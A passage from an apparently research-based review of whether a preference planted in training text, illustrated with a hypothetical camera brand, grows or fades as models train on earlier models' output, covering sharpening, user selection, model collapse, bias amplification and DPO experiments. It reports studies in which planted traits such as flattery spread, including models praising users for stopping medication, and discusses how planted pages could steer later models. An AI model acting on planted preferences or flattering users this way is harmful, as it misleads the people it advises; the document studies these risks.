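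Parikh suspects that the preference comes from the language models that judge the answers. GPT-4o rated all the pairs for Tulu 3, and preference training moved Tulu's choices towards the brands GPT-4o prefers by 8 points (90% interval 2 to 14). This is only suggestive, because Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data. A similar test on the two OLMo models, which had no single judge, found no clear shift. If Parikh is right, a judge that favours Orlick could pass on that preference through its ratings of answers that have nothing to do with cameras.

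### Selection by users

People often ask a model for several versions of something and publish the one they like best. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed what happens when the next model trains only on these selected outputs. In their theory, a user sees K candidates and picks candidate i with probability

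e^(r(xᵢ)) / (e^(r(x₁)) + … + e^(r(x_K))),

where r measures how much users like an output. They proved that the average of e^r rises in every round until the model produces only the outputs that users like best, among those that the first model could produce. With very many candidates, t rounds of selection have the same effect as one round of preference training with a penalty of β = 1/t.

Selection differs from sharpening because it can help an answer that starts far behind. Suppose that users who see one guide for each brand keep the Orlick guide 60% of the time. If they always choose between two random guides, and each new model learns the result exactly, Orlick's share goes from p to

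p² + 1.2·p(1 − p).

Orlick's share rises from 10% to 11.8% in the first round and 13.9% in the second, and passes half in the twelfth. With very many candidates, it passes half in the sixth. A temperature of 0.5 would have cut the same 10% to 1%. But if users have no preference between the brands and the guides are otherwise alike, selection does not change Orlick's expected share.

Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on toy data and small photographs, with a formula in place of real users. When the formula favoured aeroplanes, the model ended up producing little else. When it favoured pictures that a classifier could identify confidently, whatever their subject, the mixture of subjects still became increasingly uneven. Users who like confident buying guides could similarly spread a preference for Orlick if the guides that recommend it happen to sound more confident. When two thirds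 of the training data was real, the mixture of subjects stayed roughly even, and the pictures still became easier to identify.

Later work has relaxed the assumption that all users want the same thing. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, found that the process continues despite some careless or hostile selectors if their choices correlate positively with everyone else's, but that the guarantee fails if the correlation is negative. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) gives an update rule for two groups with different tastes. If the groups are equally large and have opposite preferences between Orlick and Tavant, this rule pulls a lopsided split back towards even. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) instead considers users whose tastes drift towards what the model already produces,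 which can let an early bias reinforce itself.

### How concentrated recommendations are

The census of 105 models asked for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as trees and tools, up to eight times per model. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Parikh could compare the models with American students surveyed around 2004 for 20 categories. In those categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students' first answers. These percentages combine repetition by individual models with agreement between models from different developers.

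Word frequency in ordinary text explains little of this. Of the answers models gave in each category, the one most common in large text collections was the top answer in only 14 of the 96 categories. How often a corpus mentions Orlick may therefore be a poor guide to how often a model will name it.

The brand a model names also depends on how the question is asked. In the study of taste, which covered 102 models and 42 product categories, a model asked to name a brand repeated its usual answer 89% of the time. When the researcher asked for a recommendation and then asked which one the model would pick, it chose that brand only 31% of the time. For cameras, the most common answer changed from Canon to Sony. A test that only asks a model to name a camera brand could therefore miss a planted preference that affects its advice.

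Answers to real shoppers' questions vary more. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 such questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times each. On average, 18% of all the products named across two ChatGPT answers to the same question appeared in both, compared with 29% for Gemini and 42% for AI Overviews. These are underestimates, because different names for the same product counted as different products. The brands may also have varied less than the individual products. ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini, so a later model trained on ChatGPT's text may have a clearer leaning to learn from.

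### How far variety can be restored

Raising the temperature is a poor way to get more varied output. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, studied 14 models and found that good but unlikely tokens are mixed in with unsuitable ones. Higher temperatures therefore produce nonsense before they produce much variety. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) repeatedly asked Llama 3.3 70B to name one travel destination. The answers were extremely concentrated at both T = 0.2 and T = 1, but the model gave a much wider spread when asked to state the probabilities of different destinations.

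The prompting method in *Verbalized Sampling* relies on this difference. It asks the model for several answers and the probability of each. This made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as a direct request did. On the Tulu poems, it preserved about two thirds of the base model's diversity after preference training, compared with 24% for direct requests. But the probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that on a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o reached 92.8% coverage when asked for all the answers it could give, compared with 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt.

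Asking models for something unusual mostly gets a different common answer. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, 78% of the answers were durian or rambutan. Letting models reason first tends to make their answers more conventional, as it did for 22 of 25 models that could answer with or without reasoning.

When customers give personal details, a model may recommend a wider range of cameras, since a beginner with little money and a wildlife photographer need different ones. But a customer who asked repeatedly could still get the same answer every time, and a planted preference could still decide between two cameras that suit the customer equally well.

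Web search can bring in other opinions only if the model uses it. Parikh gave Claude Opus 5.5 access to search for all 42 product categories, and it answered every question without searching. ChatGPT displayed sources in 79% of its answers to the shoppers' questions, but two answers to the same question shared only 26% of their source websites on average. These differences in sources may explain some of the differences in recommended products, though Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not test this. If so, a guide praising Orlick could influence ChatGPT's recommendations through search before any new model has trained on it.

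## Model collapse experiments and what happens to minority views

Models that train repeatedly on model output lose rare content first and quality later, which researchers call model collapse. Most collapse experiments involve no planted opinion, but they are the largest body of evidence on what text loses as it passes through several models. A planted opinion, such as praise of Orlick, might be rare enough to disappear, or common enough to push out human writing in favour of Tavant.

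### The founding experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the problem widely known with *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They then gave the model each 64-token block of the articles and had it write the next 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset and had it write another, and so on for nine generations after the first.

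The experiments measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model chooses between when predicting a real text, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced it from 115 to 34. In chains that kept none of the original text, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points in later models. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the increase was minor.

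Later models produced more of the passages that the first model was likely to produce, but also some that it would almost never have produced. For example, given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, in which rare content goes missing, from late collapse, in which the output no longer resembles the original and often has much less variety. They name three kinds of error that build up over the generations:

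- **Statistical approximation error** comes from finite samples, which can miss a rare opinion by chance. It is the main source of error, and it also drives the random drift in the Wright–Fisher model.
- **Functional expressivity error** arises when a model is too simple for its data. A single bell curve can't reproduce data with two peaks, however many examples it is fitted to.
- **Functional approximation error** comes from the training procedure, for example from the choice of what the model is rewarded for.

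The models wrote their text with beam search, which probably added to the damage. Beam search also made text more repetitive in Taori and Hashimoto's tests. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because perplexity doubled when the researchers penalised repeated phrases. The test was lenient in one respect, because every generation received prompts from human-written articles, even when it trained on none of them.

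### Rare and common preferences

Sharpening has a much stronger effect when repeated. At a temperature of 0.5, a model that gives Orlick a probability of 70% recommends it in 84% of its output, and one that gives it 10% does so in only 1%. If a second model trains only on the first one's output and writes at the same temperature, the shares become 97% and less than 0.02%, respectively.

Guo and colleagues found a similar dependence on frequency in grammar. They sorted 50 types of sentence construction into four groups by how common they were. After ten generations, the rarest group kept 32% of its original entropy (a measure of variety), while the most common group kept 88%. Irregular verbs followed the same pattern. By the third generation the models were writing "wringed" for "wrung", but "went" was still largely intact in the tenth. A common exception can evidently survive for many generations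 even when the models tend towards the regular form.

Frequency accounted for only about half of the variation in how long a construction lasted (r = 0.73). Irregular verb forms declined by 15% instead of 43% when another model scored the passages for clarity and consistency and the researchers kept the best 70%. A filter like this can protect rare forms that help readers understand a text, but there is no obvious reason it would protect Tavant, because a guide can recommend either camera clearly.

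Even if praise of Orlick is rare on the web as a whole, it can be the majority view in camera guides. It would then behave like common content and could displace praise of Tavant.

Counting how often a minority view appears can also miss losses within that view. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) trained image models on small mixtures of real and generated pictures of clothing, with some of the generated pictures randomly altered. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. If text behaves similarly, later models might keep mentioning Tavant but lose the specific reasons its owners give for choosing it.

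### Replacing old text or adding to it

In the chain with no preserved data, each new dataset replaced the old one, whereas the web mostly grows as new pages join the old ones. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared the two arrangements by training language models of 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on simple children's stories. In each round, the latest model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got steadily worse at predicting stories from the original collection. When the researchers kept all the earlier stories, later models did as well as the first or better.

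Models trained on equally large but entirely synthetic datasets still got worse, though more slowly, so the larger amount of text does not explain the difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so the experiment is a better test of keeping old data than of keeping human data.

The researchers proved the corresponding result for linear regression. The first model's error, c, comes from random noise in the original data. Each later round adds a dataset of the same size with new noise.

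Under replacement, a new model trains only on the latest dataset. It inherits the old errors through that dataset and takes on all of the new noise, so after n rounds the error is

c·n.

Under accumulation, the newest dataset makes up only 1/i of the training data in round i. Its noise therefore moves the model only 1/i as far. The error measure squares this distance, so round i adds c/i², and the total is

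c·(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) < c·π²/6 ≈ 1.64c.

After ten rounds, the error is 10c under replacement and 1.55c under accumulation. If the training set grows but contains only text from the latest model, round i adds c/i, so the total is about 2.9c after ten rounds and grows without limit. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends the bound under accumulation to other kinds of statistical model.

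The same calculation implies that accumulation preserves old errors. The noise in the original data keeps its full weight in every later model, because each model learns it from that data and copies it into the next dataset. A preference planted in the original text would also persist at full strength. One first introduced in the tenth dataset would persist too, but with only a tenth of the effect.

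New human text weakens an old preference, but much more slowly if the old text stays in the training data. In the invented example below, the original texts about cameras lean 5 points towards Orlick, and each model copies the lean of its training text exactly. Each round brings a batch of model text and an equally large batch of neutral human text. The next model trains on only these two batches under replacement, and on all the earlier text as well under accumulation.

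| Model | Lean if new text replaces old | Lean if text accumulates |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 5 | 5 |
| 2nd | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 3rd | 1.25 | 2.7 |
| 5th | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 10th | 0.01 | 1.4 |

Keeping old text protects whatever it contained, whether an honest review of Tavant or a page someone planted to sell Orlick.

Image models that Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained on photographs of faces stopped producing details such as glasses, even when all the old data was kept. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated synthetic data can end up worse than one trained on real data alone. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed for a simple statistical language model that collapse is unavoidable with only synthetic data, and estimated how much synthetic data a mixture can contain before collapse begins.

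Developers may also train on a fixed-size sample of all the data accumulated so far. Kazdan and colleagues found that this leads to slow deterioration, according to a summary in Liu and Han (2026), *A Dominant Supplier Slows Recursive Drift More Than It Steers It*. In the camera example, random sampling would leave the average lean unchanged but could easily miss an opinion that appears on only a few pages.

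### Text from several models

Text on the web comes from many models, which may slow the loss of variety. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on answers to about 15,000 questions and requests. The answers came from people, from Llama alone or from a mixture of four models. They then measured the perplexity of the fine-tuned models' answers under the original Llama, which is higher when the answers are less predictable. For the 8-billion-parameter version, average perplexity was 1.30 before fine-tuning, 1.26 after training on Llama's answers, 1.38 after the mixture and 2.68 after human answers. Mixing the sources thus prevented the narrowing but produced much less variety than human answers did.

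This experiment covered a single round of training. If only one of the four models favoured Orlick, mixing would also dilute the preference, as a lower m does in the recurrence. But if all four had learned it from the same web pages, mixing would make the wording more varied without weakening the preference.

Liu and Han followed eight small models for five generations. In each generation, the models wrote a shared pool of 2,100 texts, and each model then trained on the pool, starting from its original weights. One model, Microsoft's Phi-2, supplied between 12.5% and 90% of the pool. Raising Phi-2's share never brought the other models' text closer to Phi-2's. At 90%, the main effect was to slow the models' shared drift by about two and a half generations. Replacing half of a pool with human text also slowed the drift without changing its direction much.

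Liu and Han measured general writing style and planted nothing, so this result does not show that even a dominant supplier has little influence over later models' opinions. The main change they saw was a loss of common words such as "the" and "of", which fell from 211 to 78 per thousand words with equal shares. A model can pick up another's preference for a camera without adopting its prose style.

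The damage also took a different form than in the founding experiment. Liu and Han's models did not start repeating themselves, and their text became harder for an outside model to predict, while much of OPT-125m's output became more predictable.

### The dispute over model collapse

Some of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, including any rise in error, an error that grows without limit, a loss of variety and the disappearance of rare content. Two teams disagreed about a graph in which an image model's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, and the other said the models had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. *Model non-collapse* (2025) also says the field has no consensus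 on a precise definition.

A proof by Shumailov and colleagues shows why the definition matters for opinions. If each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one, the spread shrinks to zero while the average drifts further and further from its starting point. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the overall error grows without limit because of the drifting average, not the loss of rare values. For opinions, a shrinking spread would mean that minority views disappear, and a drifting average would mean that the models come to favor a different view, but a single error score can't be used to distinguish the two.

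Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that many of the alarming results depend on unrealistic conditions. Existing web text remains available after a model is trained, and developers of leading models don't train each one only on its predecessor's output. The researchers expect no catastrophic loss of performance from synthetic text on the web. They expect some rare content to disappear, but can't say how much or how fast. Schaeffer also co-wrote the accumulation study, so the two papers are not independent assessments.

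*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) is more pessimistic. Its theory predicts that collapse generally persists when models train on a mixture of real and synthetic data, unless the synthetic fraction shrinks towards zero. This is compatible with the accumulation result, because an error can stay within a limit and still be higher than it would be with human text alone. The dispute matters less for minority views, since even the more optimistic side expects rare content to be lost.

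### From collapse to opinions

Perplexity is almost useless for detecting a planted preference. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10 on human-written camera guides, each 500 tokens long, half of which recommend Orlick and half Tavant. If the model comes to expect Orlick 70% of the time and is otherwise unchanged, its perplexity on those guides rises to about 10.002. Standard measures of diversity have a similar weakness. Swapping the two brand names in every guide would reverse every recommendation but leave the text exactly as varied.

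Variety of wording can also fall much further than variety of meaning. The human answers that Schaffelder and Gatt collected scored 89 out of 100 for lexical diversity, and the models' answers scored 80. For variety of meaning, the human answers scored 0.97 out of 1 and the models' answers 0.95. The measure of meaning mostly reflects differences in topic, so it too could fail to detect a shift from one camera to another.

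Tests of skill come slightly closer, because they can show that some abilities grow while others shrink. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on accumulated synthetic data and tested it on school mathematics problems. They used a method from educational testing to work out which skills the model had mastered. It improved at some skills that were already strong, such as problems about money, and got worse at some weak ones, such as algebra, a pattern the researchers call a polarization of competence.

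A leading opinion might increase its lead over its rivals in the same way, but the analogy is loose. A mathematics problem has a correct answer, and Luo and colleagues used a stronger model to check the answers in the training data. As a remedy, they generated extra problems on the skills where the model failed, which raised its scores more than ordinary synthetic data did. There is no answer key for which of two similar cameras is better, so a developer could not find a fading opinion by looking for mistakes.

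Good scores on standard tests don't guarantee that a model's leanings are stable. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) found in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that bias can rise before language quality falls. A planted preference could also spread without any collapse. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) treat deliberate poisoning and collapse as separate problems, and they say it is still worth investigating whether a trait survives several rounds of distillation.

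*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared 27 released language models on 155 topics related to 12 countries, breaking 1.7 million answers into 70 million individual claims. The variety of claims rose substantially over three years, which is evidence against a steady narrowing of model output. The study can't isolate the effect of synthetic text, however, because developers changed much else in those years. Larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. On topics specific to one country, the models' answers reflected English-language knowledge more than knowledge in the local language, so a local view could remain marginal even as the total range of claims grew.

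## Experiments that follow an opinion or bias over several model generations

The most direct evidence on whether a planted opinion grows comes from three studies that measured a particular leaning in each model generation. Collapse experiments, by contrast, mostly measure how well later models write. The three studies followed a political slant, a gender gap and a set of planted traits. The slant and the gap mostly grew, while the planted traits usually persisted or faded.

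The studies trained each new generation in two ways. In reinitialised training, every model starts from the same original weights, so a leaning can spread only through the training text. In continual training, each model starts from its predecessor's weights, so it can keep a leaning that its new training text lacks.

### A political slant in GPT-2

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bias Amplification*, fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 (about 124 million parameters) on 1,518 American political news articles from 2012 to 2018, with equal numbers from outlets that the ratings company AllSides classed as left, centre and right. They had the resulting model (generation 0) continue the headlines and text in 64-token blocks, as Shumailov and colleagues had done with Wikipedia articles. They then joined the continuations into 1,518 new articles, trained generation 1 on them, and repeated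 the process up to generation 10. Decoding was deterministic, so a model always continued the same prompt in the same way.

To measure the slant, the researchers trained a separate model to classify articles by the kind of outlet they came from. This classifier had an F1 score of 0.92, where 1 would mean no mistakes, on human-written articles that were not in its training data.

The classifier labelled 46.8% of the original GPT-2's articles as right-leaning and 47.9% as centrist, leaving about 5% left-leaning. Fine-tuning on the balanced human articles raised the right-leaning share to 53.7%. Although nobody had planted a right-leaning slant, the share then climbed to 67.6% in generation 6 and levelled off. Over those generations the centrist share stayed at roughly a third, so right-leaning text mainly replaced left-leaning text.

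Wang and colleagues also examined one chain of articles, which began with an NBC News piece on why Donald Trump would struggle to soften his position on immigration. In generation 0, "undocumented immigrants" had already become "illegal immigrants". The generation 4 text praised the president as "a man of action". By generation 10 the text was mostly the words "the president" repeated, yet the classifier still gave it a 58% chance of being right-leaning. Some of the measured slant may therefore come from how the classifier handles broken text, which it never saw in training.

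### Whether human articles stopped the drift

The researchers tried three remedies. Training for 25 passes over the data instead of five slowed the drift at first, but it failed in later generations and made the text worse. The other two remedies kept human writing in the training data. The right-leaning share in generation 10 was 41.9% when every round included a random 10% of the human articles, and 42.7% when each round kept all earlier datasets. Both are well below the 53.7% of generation 0, and the quality of the text also declined less.

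An October 2024 draft reported that keeping or accumulating human articles stopped the drift. The abstract of the published version, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), *Bias Amplification*, instead states that amplification persists even when model collapse is under control. An experiment in a May 2025 revision probably explains the change. The researchers first fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 articles from centrist outlets only. The centrist share of its output then rose from 72.9% in generation 0 to 88.2% in generation 10, even though every round included some of the human articles. Holistic AI, where several of the researchers work, overstates the result in its summary, also titled *Bias Amplification*. It reports that none of the three remedies stopped the bias from growing, but two of them reduced it in the balanced experiment.

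The rise in centrist articles may not be amplification at all. Every human article in that experiment was centrist, so a model that merely copied the proportions in its training text would also have moved towards the centre. If human articles made up a tenth of each training set, the distance from 100% would shrink by a tenth in every round, and generation 10 would reach

100 − (100 − 72.9) × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 90.6%,

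slightly more than the researchers found. The same reasoning works for the balanced experiment, where a third of the human articles leaned right. Pure copying would bring the right-leaning share down to 40.4% with a tenth of human articles in each round, and to 43.5% if all the datasets accumulated. The measured shares were 41.9% and 42.7%.

A gain of about 1 therefore accounts for all three results with human articles in the mix, although three end points are too few to confirm this. A gain above 1 is needed only for the chain without human articles, which is also the chain whose text collapsed. This weakens the claim that amplification and collapse are separate problems.

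Wang and colleagues support that claim with a study of the models' neurons. Across 66 versions of GPT-2, they looked for neurons whose weights changed in step with the political slant or with text quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 tracked the slant, 1,033 tracked quality and 389 tracked both. Two unrelated groups of these sizes would share about 364 neurons by chance, so the overlap is consistent with separate causes. But they did not alter the neurons to see whether the slant or the quality changed. When they used the neurons' activity instead of their weights, only two neurons tracked quality. At their 5% significance threshold, about 460 should have appeared to do so by chance alone, which casts some doubt on the test.

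### A simulation without sampling error

Wang and colleagues argue that a bias can grow even without the sampling error that drives much of model collapse. They simulated this with 100,000 samples in each round, enough to make such error negligible.

Each sample is a number between 0 and 1, which could stand for an article's position between left and right. The simulated pretraining data follow a lopsided curve, Beta(3,2), with an average of 0.6, and the fine-tuning data follow a symmetrical one, Beta(2,2), with an average of 0.5. Ordinary maximum likelihood picks the curve that makes the data most probable. The researchers used a weighted version, in which a sample counts for more if the current model already gives it a high probability.

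With this many samples, the weighted fit is the product of the data's curve and the model's curve. The first fine-tuned model is therefore

f₀(x) ∝ x(1 − x) · x²(1 − x) = x³(1 − x)².

In later rounds the samples come from the model itself and the same model supplies the weights, so each new curve is the square of the last:

fₖ₊₁(x) ∝ fₖ(x)².

The average rises from 0.571 to 0.583 to 0.591 and approaches 0.6, while the curve narrows to a spike. With ordinary maximum likelihood, the curve keeps its shape and its average of 0.5.

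Squaring a model's probabilities has the same effect as sampling from it at a temperature of 0.5, so the simulation has sharpening built in. It confirms that sharpening can amplify a bias without any sampling error. But standard fine-tuning doesn't give extra weight to examples to which the model already assigns a high probability, so the simulation is weak evidence about what happened to GPT-2.

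### Planted traits in larger models

Roe and colleagues planted seven traits in models themselves, which is closer to the camera example. The traits were a mystical "bliss", superstitious optimism, hopelessness, flattery, misanthropy, a habit of giving harmful advice, and pessimism about the stock of the chipmaker Nvidia. The models came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families and had between 1 and 70 billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to 12 questions per trait.

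In one set of experiments, a model answered everyday requests for advice, and its answers became the fine-tuning data for the next model. Most of these chains used reinitialised training. Tiny changes in the data could reverse the outcome. Superstitious optimism grew when the researchers planted it with 24 examples and passed on 30 or 40 answers per round, but with 26 planted examples it had nearly vanished by the sixth round. Results were steadier with more data. Bliss stayed about level when each round passed on 250 or 1,000 answers, and in the longest chains it lasted for at least 20 rounds without growing.

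Another set of experiments imitated pretraining. Each model wrote free-standing documents from neutral openings, such as a headline about a teenager who wins a science competition, and the next model trained on those documents. Only 12 of 270 chains amplified the trait: five for bliss, five for Nvidia and two for harmful advice. In the examples from the 32-billion-parameter model, the trait grew when each round passed on 30 documents and stayed level or decayed when each round passed on 50.

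Random drift would produce a similar pattern, because small samples vary more. Among so many chains, a few noisy ones could by luck pass the 15-point threshold for amplification. However, some cases recurred when the researchers changed the batch size and learning rate, which suggests that luck was not the only cause.

The Nvidia test, which looks the most relevant to a brand preference, measured how cautious a model's answers were in general, not its opinion of Nvidia. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers to 12 questions about matters such as a car that makes a strange noise and a houseplant that has gone a week without water. Roe and colleagues considered pessimism about Nvidia itself "too narrow of a trait to plausibly transfer across many cycles". The five cases therefore show that a general caution sometimes grew. The experiment did not test whether a narrow opinion about one company or one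 camera brand would survive.

### Failed replications and broken text

Roe and colleagues reran the fine-tuning chains that had shown amplification, using new random seeds, which change the order of the training data and the answers the models write. Amplification appeared in 43 of 170 reruns when they kept the original planted model, but in only 1 of 170 when they also planted the trait again. None of the 20 Nvidia reruns showed amplification.

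The 1 in 170 figure partly reflects how hard it was to plant a trait with so few examples. For hopelessness, going from 14 to 16 examples raised the planted model's score from just over 5% to just over 40%, and two more examples took it past 80%. A freshly planted model could easily end up without the trait, leaving nothing to amplify. With the original planted models, hopelessness grew again in 20 of 30 reruns under reinitialised training, but superstitious optimism grew in none of 20. Amplification can evidently be repeatable once a particular model has a trait, even if it is rare overall.

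Models with an amplified trait often wrote badly. Some of the superstitious ones ended up writing little except lucky emojis, and GPT-4o-mini gave these models nearly the maximum score for superstition. A 32-billion-parameter model with the harmful-advice trait produced short, repetitive insults. A travel site would not publish such text, and a quality filter would probably remove it from a web crawl. Models with amplified flattery were a worrying exception, because they stayed superficially fluent while praising users for stopping their medication or running up credit card debt.

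### Direct preference optimisation

Amplification was much more common with direct preference optimisation, or DPO. Each training pair consists of a chosen answer, y⁺, and a rejected answer, y⁻, to the same prompt. Training reduces the average over all pairs of

−log σ( β · [ log(π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability that a fixed reference model gives it. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the model makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

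In the experiments by Roe and colleagues, the latest model wrote the chosen answers and the original model wrote the rejected ones, to imitate users who always prefer the newest model. The reference model was the one each round started from. Under continual training, superstitious optimism and bliss grew strongly in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, misanthropy grew moderately, and harmful advice hardly grew at all. The growth appeared across a wide range of settings, including when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back. With reinitialised training, the traits grew in only one configuration, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and they stopped growing after the second round.

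A simplified camera example shows why the starting weights matter so much. Suppose that a model answers every question with either "Orlick" or "Tavant", and let L be the amount by which its log-odds for Orlick exceed the original model's. Among pairs where the two answers differ, the log-odds that the chosen answer is "Orlick" are exactly L. One round of DPO shifts the starting model by some multiple of this, g·L, where g depends on β, the learning rate and the number of pairs. The two kinds of training then give

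reinitialised: L(next) = g·L

continual: L(next) = L + g·L = (1 + g)·L

Continual training amplifies the preference whenever g is above 0, reinitialised training only when g is above 1. In the table below, the original model recommends each brand half the time, the planted model recommends Orlick 60% of the time, and g is 0.5.

| Round after planting | Orlick's share, reinitialised | Orlick's share, continual |
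|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 55% | 65% |
| 2 | 53% | 71% |
| 3 | 51% | 80% |

If training continued until the loss reached its minimum, g would be 1/β. Roe and colleagues used values of β from 0.025 to 0.4, so both kinds of training would then amplify the preference. In most runs they made only one pass over 40 to 160 pairs, which probably kept g far lower. A company that trains for longer on more pairs might therefore see amplification even if it starts each model from the same weights.

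Continual training alone produced no significant amplification when the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on its own documents, without any rejected answers. In DPO, the comparison with an older model causes the shift, and continual training lets these shifts accumulate.

The models with amplified traits also stayed more coherent under DPO than in the other experiments, although their sentences had become much shorter by the fourth round. Repeated preference training is therefore the more plausible way for a slant to grow unnoticed. But it happens inside one company, when developers keep updating the same model on fresh ratings, and doesn't require any text to pass through the web. The researchers did not test pessimism about Nvidia with DPO.

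### Gender gaps in generated biographies

Proskurina and colleagues also followed a bias that the model already had. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies spread evenly over 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies for the next round of training, and the process ran for five rounds.

To test for bias, the researchers showed each model human-written biographies and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a related one, such as nurse or physician. The gap for a profession is the model's accuracy on men's biographies minus its accuracy on women's. The overall gap is the root mean square of the gaps for all 28 professions, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out.

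The models wrote the biographies in two ways. In one, they continued the first 30 tokens of a human-written biography, so close to half of the text was human-written. In the other, they wrote a whole biography when given three human-written examples. Each method had a continual and a reinitialised version. The table gives the gender gap in points, followed by the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score about 25%.

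| Round | Continual, human openings | Continual, human examples | Reinitialised, human openings | Reinitialised, human examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 | 13.2 / 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 40.6 | 17.5 / 42.2 | 16.4 / 41.5 |
| 2 | 15.4 / 39.5 | 18.8 / 38.8 | 17.4 / 40.3 | 16.4 / 40.7 |
| 3 | 15.9 / 35.5 | 15.6 / 29.2 | 14.2 / 39.9 | 18.2 / 39.8 |
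| 4 | 20.4 / 33.8 | 13.9 / 26.9 | 18.3 / 39.3 | 19.7 / 39.4 |
| 5 | 19.4 / 32.1 | 13.5 / 24.6 | 17.9 / 39.1 | 18.9 / 37.3 |

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before quality drops. In the first round, the bias gap rose by about 3 to 4 points in every setting, while the MMLU score fell by less than 2 points or not at all, which supports this conclusion. A control model trained repeatedly on the human biographies kept a gap of about 11 to 13 points, so repeated training alone does not explain the increase.

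The later rounds fit the claim less well. With continual training and human openings, the gap hardly changed between the first and third rounds, while the MMLU score fell by more than 6 points. The gap jumped to 20.4 only after the third round. The researchers also cite falling perplexity as a sign that the models still worked well, but they measured it on each round's own training text, and repetitive machine-written text is easier to predict.

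With continual training and human examples, the gap rose to 18.8 and then fell almost to its starting value. By the fifth round, however, the model scored no better than chance on MMLU, and its accuracy at recognising professions had dropped from 80% to 72%. The smaller gap is therefore unlikely to mean that the model became fairer in any useful sense, since a model that makes less use of the biography has fewer opportunities to treat men and women differently.

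Some of the changes within professions follow stereotypes. In the setting where the gap reached 19.4, the human-trained model recognised male nurses 9 points less often than female nurses, and after five rounds the difference was 43 points. Other changes look more like noise. For fashion models, recognition was 7 points higher for men at the start, 21 points higher for women in the fourth round and 24 points higher for men in the fifth. The overall gap combines both kinds of change. The researchers give one value per round with no range from repeated runs, so a movement of 2 or 3 points between rounds may mean little.

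### Why the results differ

| | Wang and colleagues | Roe and colleagues | Proskurina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the leaning | Already in GPT-2 | Planted by the researchers | Already in the model and the biographies |
| Largest model | About 124 million parameters | 70 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Training text per round | 1,518 articles | Often 30 to 160 items, up to 1,000 | 27,752 biographies |
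| Starting weights | Not clearly stated | Both kinds | Both kinds |
| Decoding | Deterministic | Temperature 0.8 for DPO | Temperature 0.9 |
| Measure | Trained classifier | GPT-4o-mini as judge | Accuracy on men and women |

The most important difference is probably where the leaning starts. The model that Proskurina and colleagues started from already had a gender gap, so reinitialised training brought the gap back in every round, much as planted pages that stay online keep supplying the same bias. Under the formula for a lasting plant, a direct contribution of 13.2 points and s·m·k of about 0.27 would make the gap settle near 18 points, roughly where both reinitialised chains ended. The traits that Roe and colleagues planted were mostly weak in the original weights, so every restart removed them and only the generated text could restore them.

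The iterated-learning theory of Ren and colleagues also predicts that leanings in the shared starting model will have an advantage. Hopelessness does not fit this pattern, because it was the trait that most often grew again in the reruns even though the original models scored only 2 to 5 out of 100 for it.

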